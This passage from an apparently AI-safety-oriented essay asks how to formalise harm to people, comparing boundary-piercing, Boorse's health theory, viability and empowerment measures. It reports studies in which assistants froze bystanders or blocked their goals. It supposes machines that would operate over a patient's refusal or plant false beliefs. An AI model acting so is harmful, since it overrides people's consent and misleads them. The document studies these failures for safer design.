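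A wholly new treatment gets the worst score. If the model gave a severed finger one chance in a billion of regrowing, a drug that regrows it would score about 30 bits for its first patient, three times as much as the stabbing. Once ten thousand patients have taken the drug, the modeller can include it among the normal influences on a human body, and it scores almost nothing for the next patient, though it does that patient as much good as it did the first. Harm also scores lower as it becomes common. In a town where everyone has breathed lead fumes for generations, a model fitted to the townspeople will predict the effects of lead quite accurately.

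Some harms don't change any prediction about the victim. One commenter imagined an enemy who knows a man called Steve well enough to create minds Steve would care about, and who then hurts those minds without Steve ever finding out. Nothing inside Steve changes, so nothing pierces his boundary.

A bias against novelty is reasonable in a stopgap. Dalrymple most wants to prevent a powerful AI system from doing something unprecedented to people, and a delay in new cures may be acceptable for that purpose. But if piercing is used as a definition of harm, it counts unusual interventions as harmful even when they are very good for people.

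One possible repair is to have the bounded model describe a healthy person, stop subtracting the errors that arise inside the body, and add up the remaining errors over many years. An untreated cancer patient would then produce errors every day until death, while a patient whose operation succeeded would soon be predictable again. Surgery would therefore score better than stabbing. But this requires describing a healthy person without relying on anyone's opinion of what is good for people.

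### Health as typical function

Doctors traditionally define health as the absence of disease, which is circular unless disease has an independent definition. Boorse (1977) set out to supply one in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*. He denies that a disease is just a bodily condition that people dislike. Being short and needing sleep are inconvenient, but neither is a disease. Cowpox is a disease even for someone whose life it saves in a smallpox epidemic.

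His *biostatistical theory* has four parts:

1. A *reference class* is a natural group of organisms that share a functional design. In practice this means one age group, of one sex, of one species.
2. The normal function of a bodily part is whatever it typically contributes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. An individual is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions, when the usual occasions arise, with at least typical efficiency.
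4. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

Pumping blood is a function of the heart, and making a sound is not, because only the pumping helps keep the animal alive. An athlete's unusually efficient heart is healthy, since only performance below the typical range counts as unhealthy. A haemophiliac whom others protect from every scratch still has haemophilia, because his blood isn't ready to clot if he is cut. People who can't regrow a lost arm aren't diseased, but they would be if humans normally regrew limbs. Boorse uses "disease" very broadly, following a medical catalogue that includes broken bones, gunshot wounds and drowning.

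He also offers a revision that counts any limit on function caused by environmental agents as a disease, even if everybody has it. He had in mind lungs irritated by polluted air, but the revision would also cover the town with the lead fumes.

Boorse regards all this as value-free because whether a kidney contributes to survival is an empirical matter. He grants that biologists' interests partly determine which goals to count, since an animal's behaviour may also serve the survival of its species or genes, or ecological balance. He chose individual survival and reproduction because he found those goals in physiology textbooks.

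Boorse's theory of health suggests a definition of harm, though he does not offer it as one. On this definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them with more disease than they would otherwise have had. Suppose a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of a thirty-year-old, which no longer focuses light on the retina as efficiently as a lens normally does. The surgery restores the patient's sight but makes a small wound, which is a new disease in Boorse's sense. A stabbing also makes a wound, but it treats no existing disease. In *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), Boorse writes that "all surgery produces pathology, if only a tiny scar", and that most surgery aims to replace a greater pathology with a lesser one.

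If harm is a departure from normal working, surgery is beneficial and stabbing is harmful, whatever the patient wishes. A new cure also counts as beneficial, because only the resulting function matters. An organ thief does harm even if he closes the wound neatly. Boorse holds that a missing kidney is a disorder, though his opponent cites three studies in which donating one had no effect on life expectancy, reproductive success or overall kidney function. But a willing donor ends up with the same disorder as the thief's victim. One can reasonably say that the donor accepts a harm, but then something other than the harm has to distinguish the transplant surgeon from the thief.

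"Greater" and "lesser" also need a ranking. Removing a gangrenous leg destroys one function to save all the others, and the theory can justify this by the patient's chances of survival. Some cancer treatments save the patient's life but leave them sterile. Boorse names survival and reproduction as the goals that functions serve, but his definition gives no way to weigh one against the other.

### Where health and benefit come apart

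Vaccination poses a problem for the theory, though probably not one that refutes it. Boorse distinguishes being healthy now from having something that will keep one healthy later. His example is Lucrezia Borgia, who supposedly took increasing doses of arsenic until she could share a poisoned dinner with her enemies. Her tolerance did not itself make her healthier, but it protected her from the poison at the dinner. A vaccinated child may run a fever for a day, and fever counts as a disease under Boorse's definition. The nurse has harmed the child if we count only that day, but over the child's lifetime the vaccine probably prevents much more disease than it causes. The criterion therefore needs a time horizon and a way to weigh present disease against the risk of future disease.

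A longer horizon doesn't help with contraception. A pill that prevents ovulation keeps a woman's reproductive system below the efficiency typical of her age, so the definition, taken literally, implies that she has a disease for as long as she takes it. A condom has the same purpose but causes no disease, because it leaves every organ able to function. Few people would choose between the two on this ground. Boorse observes that doctors prescribe contraceptives and perform elective abortions without thinking that they are treating a disease. He is right about medical usage, but if the removal of disease is the only benefit that counts, the pill's only benefit is that it prevents the medical risks of pregnancy.

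The problem is clearer with sterilisation. Boorse classes sterility as a disease, though he notes that in a world without contraception it might be a blessing to the parents of a large family. A father of six who asks for a vasectomy and a prisoner whom the state sterilises by force may end up in the same physical condition. The theory would then have to classify them identically, and by the suggested criterion both doctors would have done equal harm.

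Cosmetic nose surgery does not improve health on Boorse's account either. He thinks that many minor deformities of the nose disturb no function and so are not really diseases, although medical catalogues list some of them. Surgery to correct one of these therefore cures no disease and leaves a small scar. The patient may be delighted, but Boorse would count greater beauty as better health only on some "positive" conception that goes beyond the absence of disease. He is wary of such conceptions. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their genes allow, so anyone pursuing positive health must decide which excellences are worth having, and Boorse says this is a value judgement. Teaching someone the violin falls outside his account of health for the same reason.

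Imprisonment is the reverse case. A kidnapper who feeds a captive well and provides a treadmill need not cause any disease, but Dalrymple's definition probably does cover the confinement.

None of these cases refutes Boorse. He maintains that calling something a disease neither implies that anyone should treat it nor follows from a judgement that they should. In his view, values come in when people decide how far to pursue health. His opponent in the 2024 article, the philosopher Jerome Wakefield, wants to define disorder as requiring harm as well as dysfunction. Boorse answers that common warts and cherry angiomas (tiny red spots on the skin) are classed as disorders in medicine, though doctors tell their patients they are harmless. The two disagree about what "disorder" means, but both distinguish dysfunction from harm, so using the biostatistical theory as a definition of harm would contradict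 them both.

### The reference class objection

Critics have also attacked the theory as an account of health. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks why some groups and not others may serve as reference classes. Suppose that men of fifty average 100 on some measure of liver efficiency, and that doctors count a score below 80 as disease. A heavy drinker of that age who scores 65 has a liver disease. If heavy drinkers formed their own reference class, with an average of 70 and a cutoff of 50, his liver would be healthy. Boorse can't exclude this class by saying that heavy drinkers tend to have diseased livers, because the reference class is supposed to help determine which livers are diseased.

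Boorse requires a natural class of uniform functional design, but Kingma argues that none of these words picks out the right classes. Groups of people with a particular disease occur in nature as much as men and women do. If "natural" means common, it includes short-sighted people and excludes queen bees. Uniformity doesn't help either, because genetic syndromes can be uniform enough for doctors to recognise easily. "Design" might refer to variation that natural selection maintains, but selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia.

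Kingma's most pointed example adds sexual orientation to the list of permitted classes. Under Boorse's classes, homosexuality counts as a disease because it reduces typical reproductive functioning. Boorse accepts this but denies that homosexuality is therefore bad or needs treatment. With the additional class, gay people function normally. Kingma argues that no empirical fact favours one list over the other. She allows that the theory classifies conditions without further values once someone has fixed the classes, but she argues that fixing them is an evaluative choice.

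Boorse had answered a similar complaint about his choice of biological goals by comparing it to choosing a building material. Preferring wood to concrete for a house is a value judgement, but that doesn't make the concepts of wood and concrete evaluative. Kingma anticipated that he would say the same about reference classes, and replied that this doesn't refute her point, because people who ask whether homosexuality is a disease want to know which of the two concepts to use.

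Boorse replied directly in 2014. According to Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, his reply rests on an analogy with the word "mare". If "mare" meant an adult female mammal rather than an adult female horse, a sow would be a mare. Biologists can reject that definition without making a value judgement because they know what the word means, and Boorse thinks medical usage settles the meaning of "disease" in the same way. Werkhoven sympathises with Boorse but finds the analogy weak, because "female" means the same thing for horses and pigs, while the meaning of "statistically normal" changes with the reference class. A critic can also say that medical usage only reflects what doctors value.

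Werkhoven's own defence seems better to me than the mare, if one may put it so plainly of an argument about definitions.

He separates what a definition means from the reasons for adopting it. One can understand "statistically normal for a woman of forty" without already knowing which conditions are diseases, so the definition isn't circular, even if doctors' existing judgements helped Boorse choose his classes. Philosophers routinely test theories of causation against clear cases of causes in the same way. Werkhoven adds that even if people first sorted conditions by what they disliked, a descriptive property might still underlie the sorting. He also doubts that they sorted them that way, since people sometimes welcome a disease.

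In *A note on being healthy*, Wiśniewski (2012) proposed choosing reference classes by their members' prospects of survival and reproduction. But the very old have poor prospects of both, and Boorse needs them to have their own class. *Health as a Secondary Property* concedes that nothing objective favours grouping people by age and sex over postcode or make of car, but denies that this makes health a matter of values. These two claims are at least coherent, because a choice can be arbitrary without expressing an opinion about how people should live.

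Boorse also replied that rival concepts of disease exist only in the minds of philosophers. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, tests this against medical practice. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones, when a patient's bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. They compare both elderly women and elderly men with young women, which is the wrong reference class for either group by Boorse's rules. They do this because they want the diagnosis to reflect the risk of a fracture, and comparing eighty-year-olds with each other would make a dangerous level of fragility look normal. Binney traces the practice to an ethical intuition that people with the same risk should receive the same diagnosis.

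Boorse knew about the case of elderly women and suggested that old age might not be a genuine stage of human design, in which case biology itself would make young adults the proper standard. He recognised that this would make the menopause pathological, which medicine doesn't accept. The suggestion also gives no reason to compare old men with young women. Osteoporosis is good evidence that doctors sometimes choose a reference class to suit a purpose, but they can want fewer broken hips without having a complete account of what is good for people.

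### Typical people and operating conditions

Dalrymple's definition needs a reference class as much as Boorse's does. His fifth answer allows gifts of food as long as the recipient has the typical amount of control over accepting them. A toddler being fed by a parent has much less control than a typical adult, so the model must at least account for age. His fourth answer relies on a typical ability to walk to nearby streets, which many people don't have.

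Narrowing the class until it fits each individual doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a host serves peanuts to a guest with a severe allergy. A model of people in general predicts that the guest will be fine, so the guest's collapse is a large error and the peanuts pierce. A model of people with peanut allergies predicts the collapse, so the peanuts pass. Now suppose a nurse gives a diabetic patient insulin. A model of people in general wrongly predicts that the dose will lower the patient's blood sugar dangerously, while a model of diabetics correctly predicts that it will restore normal blood sugar. To get both cases right, the modeller must use the broad class for the peanuts and the narrow one for the insulin, and the obvious reason to do so is that the peanuts harm the guest and the insulin helps the patient.

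"Operating conditions" has the same ambiguity. A pump's manufacturer decides what the pump is for and then states the temperatures at which it should run. No one has specified such conditions for people. Dalrymple equates being within operating conditions with not being "out-of-distribution", which makes it depend on how common a condition is in some population. A level of noise that is ordinary in a shipyard would be extraordinary in a monastery. If he instead meant the conditions in which people do well, he would need to explain what doing well is.

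Boorse can appeal to an established medical practice that his theory tries to describe, but Dalrymple has no comparable practice to fix the meaning of a typical boundary. However, Dalrymple also needs less precision. Boorse remarks that the exact line between health and disease is usually academic, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Similarly, a bullet through the heart would break the model of a living person in almost any reference class. A cautious designer could use many classes at once and forbid any action that pierces the boundary in any of them. That rule would stop the host from serving the peanuts, but it would also stop the nurse from giving the insulin.

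## Survival and later options

An hour after dinner, the guest with the peanut allergy may be dead, while the diabetic who had an insulin injection feels better. An observer can see this difference without choosing a reference class for either of them. So perhaps a criterion should depend only on the condition a crossing leaves the agent in, not on how the crossing happened or how unusual it was.

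### Violation and dissolution

After a workshop on boundaries, Lakin drew a similar distinction between violating a boundary, which leaves the victim able to maintain one afterwards, and dissolving it, which doesn't. In his examples, injecting harmless saline into another person's arm violates that person's boundary, while injecting a deadly poison dissolves it. He likewise contrasts stealing something from a house with burning the house down, and slipping into a closed country with overthrowing its government. Lakin thinks preventing dissolution is more important for safety than preventing violation.

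An observer could check whether a boundary has dissolved without knowing what anybody wants, for example by seeing whether the skin still heals and the householder still locks the door. This check separates a successful operation from a fatal stabbing, but it does not clearly separate organ theft from willing donation, because the victim and the donor both heal and go on maintaining a boundary in much the same way. It also does not measure the benefit of removing a tumour that would have destroyed the boundary, since a successful operation and a saline injection both leave the boundary in place.

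One reader pointed out that enough small violations can amount to a dissolution. Someone might force saline into a person several times a day, steal from a house so often that the owner can't build up any property, or cross a border so often that the guards can no longer enforce the immigration laws. No single injection causes the dissolution, so the difference between a violation and a dissolution seems to be one of degree. We then need to measure how well an agent maintains itself and how much each crossing improves or worsens that.

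### What information is worth to a survivor

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer such a measure, though they designed it for another purpose. They wanted to separate meaningful information from mere correlation. A bird that has hidden food for the winter carries a good deal of information about the forest in its memory. It needs some of this to stay alive, and the rest makes no difference. Their method for finding what the information is worth has four steps:

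1. Choose a *viability function*, V, which measures how well the system exists at some later time.
2. Let the system and its environment run, and record V.
3. Scramble the correlations between system and environment, for instance by putting each bird in a random forest. Run them again and record V.
4. Take the difference.

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

The displaced birds can't find their stores and more of them die, so the value is high. Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how fast they crumble, so the value for rocks is close to zero.

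The value of knowledge can also be negative. In one simulation, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, one of which holds food. It eats once it is within one place of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. It starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Only about 1.37 of those bits matter, because food in any of the three middle places is already within reach. The knowledge is worth 22.1 bits of viability to an agent that walks towards food, and −13.7 bits to one that walks away from it, which would do better with a random belief.

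This is an improvement on infiltration, which can never be negative. But the sign comes from the viability function, and the size depends heavily on the internal entropy assumed for the dead state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set it at 100 bits, reasoning that there are many more ways of being dead than of being alive. With 50 bits, the value for the food-seeker would have been roughly half as large.

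Judging surgery by this theory extends it well beyond its stated claims. The theory assigns value to the information that a system has about its environment, but a patient can benefit from an operation without knowing anything about it. The article comes closest to this case when it suggests, as future work, scrambling the information that the environment has about the system. Its example is the artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood sugar and supplies insulin to match. Like that device, a surgeon who knows which patients have tumours is part of the environment and has information about the system.

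With this extension, the method can handle a case that the average causal effect could not. In this case, a doctor gives the two-sided drug to exactly the ill half of a ward, and a poisoner gives it to exactly the well half. Scrambling either one's knowledge is equivalent to injecting half the ward at random, which leaves half the patients well. If viability is the probability of being well, the doctor's knowledge is worth 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the poisoner's is worth 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

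However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, V = −S, as their viability function, which gives a different answer in this ward. A ward where everyone is well and a ward where everyone is ill are both completely predictable, so each has an entropy of 0, while the randomly injected ward has an entropy of 1 bit. The doctor's knowledge and the poisoner's therefore both score +1. The full version of the theory also counts the entropy inside each state, and would give the two different scores if we assumed that illness has more internal entropy than health.

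### Low entropy and being alive

Negative entropy has two attractions. It connects the theory to thermodynamics, and it puts a ceiling on a system's chance of survival. The states in which a system can go on maintaining itself, its *viability set*, are usually a tiny fraction of all its possible states. If there are |X| possible states, |A| of them viable, then approximately

P(viable) ≤ (log₂|X| − S) / (log₂|X| − log₂|A|)

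If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2¹⁰ are viable, an entropy of 55 bits means it has at most about an even chance of being viable.

Under this bound, high entropy rules out a good chance of survival, but low entropy doesn't guarantee one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and add that humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while becoming something else. A frozen corpse also has low entropy. Among living people, a prisoner scores slightly better on this measure than a free person, because the prisoner's whereabouts are easier to predict. Low entropy is at best a necessary condition for being alive, and it is very little evidence of wellbeing.

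Kolchinsky and Wolpert also discuss using the probability of being in the viability set, but they worry that nobody can specify the set. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living arrangements by a factor of around 2 to the power of 46 million. This matters less for people, since a doctor can usually tell whether a patient is alive without listing any arrangements. Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the scientist chooses the function in either case. They defend the choice on the grounds that an agent nearly always has to exist to get anything else it might value.

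### An operation judged by survival

Suppose an illness kills half of untreated patients within a year, and an operation kills one in ten and cures the rest. If viability is the probability of being alive after a year, the operation raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 and scores +0.4. A stabbing that lowers a healthy person's chance from 0.99 to 0.69 scores −0.3. The comparison also gives the right result for the peanut, the insulin and the rescue of the drowning swimmer, because it uses each person's own prospects.

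An act that doesn't change someone's chance of survival scores 0, whatever its other effects. The saline scores 0, and so does keeping someone captive but well fed. Stealing a kidney scores close to 0 if donors live as long as other people. Kidnapping someone from a war zone and locking them in a safe basement gets a positive score.

The score also depends on when one measures it. If the operation's deaths all occur on the first day, when the illness has killed almost nobody, the score after one day is about −0.1. After a hundred years it is 0, because everyone has died with or without the operation. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing a timescale between a tenth of a second and a century, but that range is too wide to narrow the choice much. Adding up expected years of life would avoid picking a single date, though a year in a coma would count as much as any other.

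Forcing the operation on an unwilling patient changes none of these numbers. It still scores +0.4, however badly the surgeon wrongs the patient.

Refusals are a problem for maximising viability even when nobody uses force. Suppose the patient is a singer with a tumour in her throat, and she would lose her voice in the operation. She understands the figures and refuses. Respecting her decision leaves her with a survival chance of 0.5 instead of 0.9, so a machine that maximised viability would operate. It would also operate for a gain of 0.01, unless its objective included a value for her voice.

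Euthanasia is an even harder case, because a measure based on survival can't distinguish it from murder at any date. Suppose a woman with a few weeks to live is in severe pain and asks her doctor for a lethal injection, in a country where this is legal. The injection lowers her chance of being alive at the end of the week from nearly 1 to 0, as a murder would. It doesn't change her chance of being alive at the end of the year, because she would have died by then anyway. But the same is true of murdering the patient in the next bed, who has the same illness and wants every remaining day. Morphine that relieves the woman's pain without affecting how long she lives scores 0 at every date.

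### Counting what a person can still do

A captive and a free person may have the same life expectancy, but the captive can do far less in that time. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Salge and colleagues think people prefer health to sickness, and freedom to imprisonment, partly for the same reason.

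*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, turns this into a number. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the later states that the agent can sense:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions over some period, S′ is the state it senses afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Earlier, channel capacity measured what an outside cause could do to a patient, whereas here the patient is the cause. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If every action leads to the same outcome, or the outcome depends only on chance, empowerment is 0.

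In the surgical example, suppose a well patient has 3 bits. An ill patient, who can choose only between the bed and a chair, has 1 bit, and a dead patient has 0. Without the operation, half the patients die and the others stay ill, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 bits. With the operation, 90% recover and 10% die, so the expected value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 bits.

Empowerment also applies in the same way to two acts that Dalrymple had to treat differently. Pouring concrete around someone's house and destroying their food both reduce what they can bring about, though the loss of food takes longer to do so.

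The relabelling argument doesn't apply directly to empowerment, because a well person's actions affect what happens next more than an ill person's do, so the two states differ in more than name. But the argument does apply to the outcomes a person can choose among, since empowerment is 3 bits whether the choice is among eight soups or eight careers.

### How far ahead to look, and at what

A patient under general anaesthesia can't do anything, so her empowerment over the next hour is 0. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. A machine that calculated empowerment only an hour ahead would therefore rate anaesthesia, or even a nap, as being as bad as death. If it calculated a month ahead, the patient would have woken up by then and the 2.7 bits would count.

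Short horizons can also hide harm. Over the next ten seconds, a prisoner and a free person can each reach any corner of the room they are in, so imprisonment seems harmless. Some recent versions of empowerment give gradually less weight to later states instead of using a sharp cutoff, but then the designer has to choose a discount rate.

The designer must also decide which states count, because if all of them do, a child rearranging a sandpit has far more bits available than a head of state deciding whether to sign a treaty. The definition in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a *sensor*, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If a surgeon removed the singer's larynx, a sensor that recorded sounds would show a large loss, while one that recorded only her location would show none.

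Salge and colleagues hoped that the formalism would need only minor adjustments between situations, but acknowledged that choices in applying it can affect the result. For the singer, the choice of sensor can determine whether the operation counts as good for her. The obvious way to choose is to ask what she cares about.

### Options people choose to lose

People sometimes go to great trouble to have fewer options. A woman who enters a convent and takes permanent vows gives up most of the options she had the week before. Her empowerment presumably falls over any horizon longer than a day or so, so by that measure the friend who drove her to the convent helped to harm her. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar problem for its own method. We don't want AI assistants to stop people having children, even though a family with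 a child has many fewer places to go on holiday.

Empowerment does better than Boorse's theory on the contraceptive pill, since the pill lets a woman decide whether to conceive. Sterilisation is a harder case. The father of six with his vasectomy and the forcibly sterilised prisoner both lose the ability to have another child and gain the ability to have sex without risking one, so their scores are the same if we look only at what each man can do afterwards.

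Ten years of violin practice take up time the student could have spent learning carpentry, plumbing and Greek. Whether the practice raises empowerment depends on how finely we divide outcomes. If all violin sounds count as one outcome, a beginner can bring it about as well as a soloist can, and the practice added no empowerment. If every sonata counts as a separate outcome, the soloist can bring about many more outcomes than the beginner.

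*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) equates empowerment with the number of skills an agent could carry out from its present state. By this measure, someone with a mediocre grasp of ten trades might be more empowered than someone who has mastered one, depending on what counts as one skill. The agents in the paper maximise their own empowerment, which leads them to do things like build a house in the game Crafter. This is good evidence that maximising its options can lead an agent to look after itself, but it doesn't show whether a person is better off with more options.

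One can instead define disempowerment by a person's values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, focuses on whether people are true to their own values. On this definition, the woman in the convent may not have lost anything. Conversation transcripts rarely show what someone's authentic values are, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. This potential exists, for example, when a doctor controls both a patient's treatment options and the patient's understanding of their own health. The study also describes how small losses compound over time, as they would with the repeated injections of saline.

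### Experiments on helping people

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use empowerment to help people whose goals an AI system doesn't know. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's ability to affect the environment. They estimated that ability by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied.

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in more complicated settings. They used *effective empowerment*, the influence that a person's actual behaviour has on later states, in place of the greatest influence the person could have. In their first test, a simulated person walked across a grid towards a goal while the assistant moved obstacles. With two obstacles, the old and new methods performed about equally well. On harder versions, with up to ten obstacles, the new method did much better, and the old one did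 worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test used the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human play. The scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
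| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen. The Cramped Room scores also show that an assistant with a poor estimate of empowerment can do far more damage than one with no aim.

Myers and colleagues also proved a connection between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward, β measures how reliably the person acts on their goals, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward if the horizon is long enough and two assumptions hold. The first is that the person can eventually reach every state, which is a problem for medicine because a dead patient can't reach any other state. The second is that the person's possible goals favour no state over any other, so wanting to be ill is as likely as wanting to be well. Most people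 want to be well, and knowing this is a large part of why we think surgery helps them.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a related method on 18 human programmers. Their assistant was trained to suggest code only while the continuation was predictable to a language model, and then to stop so that the programmer could make the next real decision. They compared it with a model without this training that could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Each participant worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which.

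Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the empowering assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333. In a separate test, a language model played the programmer, and its success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with the empowering assistant than with a conventionally trained one.

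All the problems came from competitive programming, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time. The results are encouraging for work where a person can easily reject or undo what the assistant does, but a surgical incision is hard to undo.

### One person's options against another's

These experiments had only one person to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant, and varied what the assistant could do. They trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less influence over the next three steps than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the proportion of grids in which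 this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some grids the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In others it made a bottleneck out of boxes and stood in it. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the bystander came near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that such an assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, whereas one that raises empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to intervene.

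The assistant did one kind of harm by omission. When the bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant did not move the box, because the user never needed to go there. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Dalrymple compares an act with doing nothing, so leaving the bystander trapped would not count under his definition.

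Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about how much weight each person should get.

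Summing empowerment across people can favor killing one person to save others, a well-known problem in medicine. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy person who has 3 bits and uses the organs to cure five ill people who have 1 bit each. If each cured person then has 3 bits, total empowerment rises from 8 bits to 15.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure that makes such trades harder. They count the goals that a person could attain, and give extra weight to goals that the person could attain reliably:

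power = log₂ Σ C²

C is the probability that the person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Two outcomes that a person can bring about for certain are worth 1 bit, while four that they can each bring about half the time are worth 0. In all five training runs of a small simulation, a robot with no information about a person's actual goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way.

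In Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the power of different people is combined as

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those who have least. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two outcomes, but gains to two other people can. In the transplant case with ξ = 1, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 5 × ½ + ⅛ = 2.625 to 5 × ⅛ + 1 = 1.625. A smaller sum means more total power, so the killing still counts as an improvement. It also does at ξ = 2, but at ξ = 3 it counts as a loss. Heitzig and Potham call ξ a normative parameter, and the discount rates and the weight on reliability are others. A designer who raised ξ to 3 because of the transplant case would be relying on a moral judgement about that case.

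Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to hand over the means of self-harm only if it believes the person will most probably not use them. In the case of euthanasia, this means that the surer the robot was that a dying patient wanted a lethal drug, the less likely it would be to supply one. They also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs helped people attain more goals.

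But their measure can distinguish the father of six from the prisoner, because it counts what a person can choose beforehand as well as what they can do afterwards. If a robot performs a vasectomy only on request, a man can bring about either of two outcomes, which counts as 1 bit. If it performs one whatever he says, he can't affect the outcome and loses that bit. The robot would also have reason to check before doing something irreversible. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys, the discounted probability that the person gets what they wanted rises from about 0.89 to 0.96.

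This scale gives any single choice only limited value, though. Suppose the patient with the deadly illness will refuse the operation if anyone asks her. Asking gives her 1 bit of choice now and an expected 0.5 bits later, while operating without asking gives her 2.7 bits. If we add the bits, respecting her refusal scores 1.2 bits lower than operating, unless we give the choice about her own body more weight than other choices.

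## Consent as the agent's own opening of its boundary

If we add up bits, a patient's refusal counts as one option among many, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. We could instead let her decide whether the crossing may happen. On this view, a surgeon differs from an attacker because the patient opened her boundary to the surgeon, and nobody else has to work out whether the operation is good for her.

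### Opening from the inside

Critch suggests something like this view of consent in a short passage on non-violent crossings in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule, which describes how its inside and its perceptions determine what it does next, leads it to open its boundary. If Alex doesn't interfere with Bailey's decision rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open its boundary too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

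Critch doesn't spell out what it takes to respect a decision rule. He has just shown that a decision rule describes an organism perfectly only if infiltration is zero, so respecting Bailey's rule can't mean that it keeps predicting Bailey correctly throughout the exchange. Suppose Alex might pass on any of four equally likely pieces of DNA. Bailey's next inner state then carries 2 bits about which piece it received, and it would carry the same 2 bits if Alex had forced the DNA in. But in the consensual case, Bailey's own rule produced the opening one step earlier. So this criterion has to depend on the history of a crossing as well as its size.

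Critch also speculates that protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, and thinks there may be a theorem to that effect. Such a theorem wouldn't show which protocols are fair, since protection rackets also emerge. He admires the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a direct account of how science, a powerful non-human institution, should treat people.

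In a later post, Critch uses an electrician as his human example. Outsiders normally affect a home only through the decisions of the person who lives there, so an electrician may not sneak in and unplug a heater, even to prevent an electrical fault. Once the resident asks for repairs, the electrician may affect the home, but only through those repairs, which act as a second boundary, between the electrician and the rest of the resident's life. An electrician who hacked a broken thermostat to send emails from the resident's account would be going beyond the job, even though they were working only on electrical equipment. Critch doesn't think small departures warrant a complaint to the company, such as the electrician making a joke after overhearing a phone call about a television show.

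Dalrymple wants such a rule for a practical reason. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he imagines a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without "boundary protocols", an overzealous guardian of boundaries might stop the surgery, and the patient could do nothing about it. Dalrymple thinks Critch's full vision of these protocols would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries if it worked, but he admits that he can't see how to fill in the mathematics and hopes that Critch can.

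### Would a refusal have stopped it?

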